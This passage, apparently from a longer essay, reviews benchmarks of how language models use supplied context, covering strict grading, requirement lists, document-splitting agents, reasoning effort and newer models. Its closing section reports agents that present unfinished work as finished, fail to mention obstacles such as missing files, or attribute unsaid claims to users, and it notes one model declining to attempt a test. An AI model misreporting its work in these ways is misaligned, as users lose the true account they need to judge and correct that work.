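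Scores also depended on what the models had to do with the new material. The models did much better at finding and applying provisions in regulations than at advising on a legal dispute, which takes more judgement. They did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to work out a general law from data or reason inside a simulated environment. Scores fell as inputs got longer, so trouble accessing the material may explain some failures, though the longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

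### How all-or-nothing grading affects the scores

Each task has a list of yes-or-no checks, 16.6 on average, and an answer earns credit only if it passes all of them. If a model passes each of $n$ checks with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of solving the task is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^n$$

On tasks with 17 checks each, a model that passes 95% of checks would solve 42% of tasks, and one that passes 76% would solve about 1%.

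Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 passed 76.0% of the individual checks and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If its mistakes were independent of each other, it would have solved only about 1% of the tasks, so they must be concentrated in some of them.

Most failures do not appear to be near misses, although Zhong and colleagues describe them that way. Of the roughly 1,470 tasks GPT-5.1 failed, it missed just one check in only 281, and it missed about five on average. Forgiving a single missed check would raise the score substantially, from 22.6% to about 37%, but most tasks would still be unsolved.

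Strict grading also magnifies the grader's errors. If GPT-5.1, the grader here, wrongly rejected 1% of the points an answer got right, a perfect answer to a task with 17 checks would fail 16% of the time. People who reviewed 100 of its graded answers found its judgements over 90% accurate. Even a perfect model might therefore score well below 100%, but grading errors of this size can't explain a score of 24%.

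Whether it is fair to require a model to pass every check depends on the task. A drone flight plan without airspace clearance is useless, however good the rest of it is. The share of checks passed is a better measure of how much of a document a model has understood.

### Retrieval and unstated requirements

Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods of improving GPT-5.1's answers, and none did much better than having the model read the whole context without help. The methods scored between 19.0% and 23.3%, compared with 22.6% for the model alone. Some retrieved passages or restructured the text, which should have helped if poor access caused the failures. Others had the model reflect on its answer or check it against a list it had written.

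Zhong and colleagues describe these as runs of the full benchmark, but all twelve scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300. For example, 20.67% is 62 out of 300. The scores therefore probably come from a smaller sample, in which chance could easily move a result by two or three points. Some of the methods may have helped too little to detect, but a large benefit would still have been visible. Retrieval could also add little when the whole text was short enough to read.

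Zhong and colleagues think the models mostly miss specifications, their term for rules in the context about what a valid answer must include or how it must look. In their example, a model has to log anomalies in a stream of events, and the context requires an exact warning phrase in the log if an event number is missing. A model that notices the gap but omits the phrase has failed. Similarly, Mira's handbook might say, in a chapter on answering staff questions, that every leave figure must come with its expiry date. The answer "28 days" would then be correct but incomplete.

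They classified 55.4% of the checks as about specifications, 22.6% as about content, and the rest as ambiguous. Only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5% could be traced to the task or its context, so a search based on the question would miss many of them.

Specifications account for more of the failures than content does, mainly because more of the checks are on specifications. They are not clearly harder, since GPT-5.1 passed 76.7% of the checks on specifications and 73.4% of those on content.

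Their own method has the model list the requirements in the context before it answers, then check its draft against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, from 14.1% to 19.4%. For GPT-5.1, the list alone raised the score to 26.1%. A list made for a different task lowered it from the original 22.6% to 19.8%, so the benefit came from the list's content, not the extra step.

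These gains support the view that models can reason, but unreliably. With the same weights and text, the model did better once it had stated the requirements. Part of the gain may come from the examples in the prompt, which were sample lists from other tasks in the style of the graders' checks. Without these examples, the full method scored 26.7%.

The remaining failures are harder to attribute to an obstacle, because in 83% of the checks that GPT-5.1 still missed, its own list had at least partly covered the requirement. The model also had the context and a chance to repair its answer.

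*Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. It used CL-bench Life, a companion test with 405 tasks about chats, activity logs, document revisions and other everyday records. In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and says they are uncomfortable with chess notation. Two messages later, the user asks which moves would have been better. Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6 Luna all answered in chess notation.

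Across the test, these four models passed 81% of the checks whose main words mostly appeared in the user's final request, but 67% of the rest. Shared words are a rough measure, and the remaining checks may also be harder for other reasons, such as requiring a complete list.

When Qi and colleagues had the models turn each request into questions about the conversation before answering, the average share of tasks solved rose from 14.6% to 21.0%. For GPT-6 Luna, the largest gain came from a fixed set of instructions, such as to include every qualifying item and to take later corrections into account. These alone raised its score from 12.1% to 17.0%, and the questions raised it to 18.8%. Having the model check and repair its answer afterwards made no reliable difference for any of the four models, though it had added two points in Zhong and colleagues' test.

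A better prompt can help models catch some of what they miss, and it works best before they start writing. Even with this help, the models failed about four in five tasks under strict grading.

### Training models to use long texts

Longpre and colleagues' T5 model learned to follow passages over its memory after training on swapped names. But a study presented in 2026 at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics, found that training models with context made them rely on it more and weakened their recall from memory. That trade-off is good for Mira's leave, but it would be bad if the handbook's first-aid chapter misstated the dose of a painkiller and the model no longer remembered the right one.

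Training can also change how a model reads. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a small Qwen model that learned to divide long documents among copies of itself. Each copy can hold only 8,000 tokens and has two tools, one for reading part of the document and one for giving a task to a new copy. To count something, a copy splits its part in half and gives each half to a new copy, and this repeats until the pieces are small enough to read. Each copy then returns its total to the copy that gave it the task. When order matters, each copy reads one piece and passes its running result to the next.

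The models without this training mostly used the tools badly. GPT-5.4 sometimes tried to read the whole document at once and sometimes passed on the original question unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the text, but it created so many copies that a 100-question test cost more than $300, and its counts were still too high.

The table shows scores on Oolong-synth, averaged over three kinds of question (totals, particular users and dates). The second Qwen column shows scores for the model before this training. That version could not take the longer documents.

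| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4, whole document | Qwen, trained to divide | Qwen, whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 53.6 |
| 20,000 | 66.6 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| 40,000 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 38.8 |
| 80,000 | 53.9 | 56.1 | – |
| 160,000 | 55.6 | 46.4 | – |
| 320,000 | 47.9 | 47.0 | – |

The trained model's results are impressive for a small model, but they are not enough evidence for the paper's conclusion that it is as strong as GPT-5.4 on documents of more than 40,000 tokens. Each score comes from only 30 questions, so its standard error could be as high as nine points. The trained model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 at 80,000 tokens, much lower at 160,000 and about the same at 320,000.

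The results are more useful as a test of how document length affects performance. From the shortest documents to the longest, GPT-5.4 lost 24 points and the trained model lost 14. Dividing the text therefore seems to remove some of the harm from length, as expected if models can handle short pieces but struggle with the whole. The rest of the loss has other causes, such as copies putting an item in the wrong category or combining totals incorrectly, and a longer document gives them more chances to make these mistakes.

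Dividing the work badly can also lose information that a single model reading the whole document would have had. One task in the older RULER test is to find the most common words in a document. The trained model's score on this task fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000 because its copies did not pass on everything they had counted.

### More thinking

Thinking mode helped models with invented languages and with grading against unusual reference answers, but it helped much less on CL-bench. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's score there from 21.2% to 23.7%. GPT-5.2 did not improve on several kinds of task and did worse on some.

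Directing the reasoning worked better than increasing it. GPT-5.1 scored 28.1% with medium effort and a list of requirements, more than with high effort and no list. To check whether the extra computing explained this, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 use a comparable amount to criticise its own answer, take a majority vote among several answers or follow lists that were not tailored in the same way. It scored between 22.7% and 24.7%. A model that has overlooked a rule can reason for a long time and still leave the rule out.

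Thinking can also help a model recall facts. Researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel (2026) found that reasoning before answering let models recover facts stored in their weights that they could not give when answering directly. This fits the distinction between competence and performance, since a fact that appears after reasoning must already have been stored.

Better recall has a drawback for grounded answers, because the model can answer from memory instead of the supplied context. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) found that reasoning models used the supplied context less than models that answered directly. This may be because a model that writes more before answering also recalls more of what it already knows. If so, the effect should depend on the instructions. Thinking helped graders follow a reference answer that contradicted their memory, but they had been told exactly what to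 compare. Someone who asks an open question about a document usually doesn't say how much outside knowledge the model may use.

More thinking therefore isn't a general remedy for ungrounded answers. It helps with calculations and long chains of facts because it gives a model more steps in which to apply a rule it has identified. But it doesn't reliably help the model identify the rule, and it may reinforce the answer from memory.

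### Newer models

A fair comparison between model generations uses the same questions, grading and settings. Few published comparisons keep all three the same, but those in the table at least use the same test.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | GPT-5.1: 23.7% | GPT-5.4: 27.9% |
| CL-bench | Gemini 3 Pro: 15.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 20.8% |
| Professional workbooks | Gemini 3.1 Pro: about 10% | Gemini 4 Argon: 38.3% |
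| Altered riddles | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 47.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 86.0% |
| Oolong-synth, 128,000 tokens | GPT-5: 46.4 | GPT-5.2: 23.1 |

The later CL-bench scores come from a list of benchmark results that the newsletter The Aggregate Digest (2026) published in late May. GPT-5.4 was then in first place, only 4.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1. It ran at a higher effort setting, which may account for part of that lead. The scores predate the leading models of late 2026, so they don't measure how well those models learn from new material.

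Progress has also been uneven, and newer models do not always follow their context better. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1 on CL-bench. Dou and colleagues found that it often lost track of chains of cause and effect in long contexts and broke rules that the context stated outright. GPT-5.2 also lost more accuracy than any other model tested when it had to answer from implausible passages, and it scored low on Oolong-synth largely because it declined to try.

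*GDP.xlsx* (2026), the test of professional workbooks, shows much faster progress. It compared 20 model set-ups as of September 2026, with five attempts at each task. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, far more than chance would explain. The newer version also did better in the other two cases where two versions of one model were tested. But the best model failed most of its attempts, and the median score was 19.3%.

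SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of tests, recorded even larger jumps in November, according to 快科技's news report *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). Tencent's Hy4 scored 88.9 for very long contexts, 41 points above its preview version. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 73.6 for controlling hallucination (false or unsupported statements), 40.6 points above the previous version.

Such jumps may partly reflect whether a model finished the tests in time. 快科技 reports, alongside the coding results, that the earlier Qwen ran out of time on 69% of SuperCLUE's tests and the new one on none. Hy4 scored only 50 for following precise instructions, the highest score of any Chinese model. A model can evidently become good at handling long texts well before it reliably follows the instructions in them.

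Qi and colleagues' experiment gives a similar impression. When CL-bench Life came out earlier in 2026, the best of ten models solved 19.3% of its tasks. Of the four models in the experiment, answering directly, Kimi K3 solved 19.0%, Grok 4.7 solved 17.5%, GPT-6 Luna 12.1% and GLM-5 9.9%. The figures show that a model from the second half of 2026 can still overlook a preference the user stated two messages earlier. They don't measure progress within one family, because none of the four is a successor to the earlier leader and GPT-6 Luna is not OpenAI's leading model.

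Some failures have clearly shrunk. Irrelevant remarks in school arithmetic now do little harm, at least when they are truly irrelevant, and Gemini's improvement on altered riddles is too large to be due to chance. In those cases, the relevant information fits in a sentence or two. Failures have lasted longer where a model must notice and satisfy many scattered requirements. Strict grading exaggerates this contrast, because a riddle needs only one correct answer, while a CL-bench task must pass all of its roughly 17 checks.

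Other apparent improvements come from a change in the test. For example, when tasks were spread over a conversation, GPT-4o's performance fell less in the later experiment than in the first, although the model was the same.

### Missing files and unfinished work

In ordinary work, a model often has to gather its own material, and it can then also fail to say what it did not find. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

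GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in this test, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In the research tasks, models relied on their first attempts, much as models in the conversation experiments stuck to their early answers. They also struggled to pick out the key findings. Part of the problem is judgement, which a bigger context window would not fix.

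Arena, a company that ranks AI models, looked for related faults in more than 90,000 real sessions with AI agents. 字母榜's *坐在马化腾身旁的姚顺雨，拿到中国第一* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports the results for 27 models. One fault, a plain failure of grounding, was attributing to users things they had not said and that their own evidence contradicted. It was most common in professional writing, at 13.7%.

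Reporting unfinished work as finished was even more common. It happened in about one in ten sessions on average, and in 48% of debugging sessions. The rate was 2.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 13.2% for Tencent's Hy4 Preview. The sessions came from people's own work, so some of the difference between models may come from the tasks their users chose.

OpenAI found that its next models did worse on a related problem. Its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

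If an agent gets an error message when it tries to open a file, the message becomes part of its context. A report that omits the error leaves out a fact the user needs, which breaks the first of Lee, Joo and colleagues' conditions for a grounded answer. If the leave chapter were missing from Mira's files, the assistant could still answer "28 days" from general knowledge, and she would have no reason to doubt it. Better access would prevent this by supplying the chapter, but it would not train the assistant to say when a chapter is missing.

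OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. The models could evidently report a missing file, but often did so only when their context included an instruction to do so.
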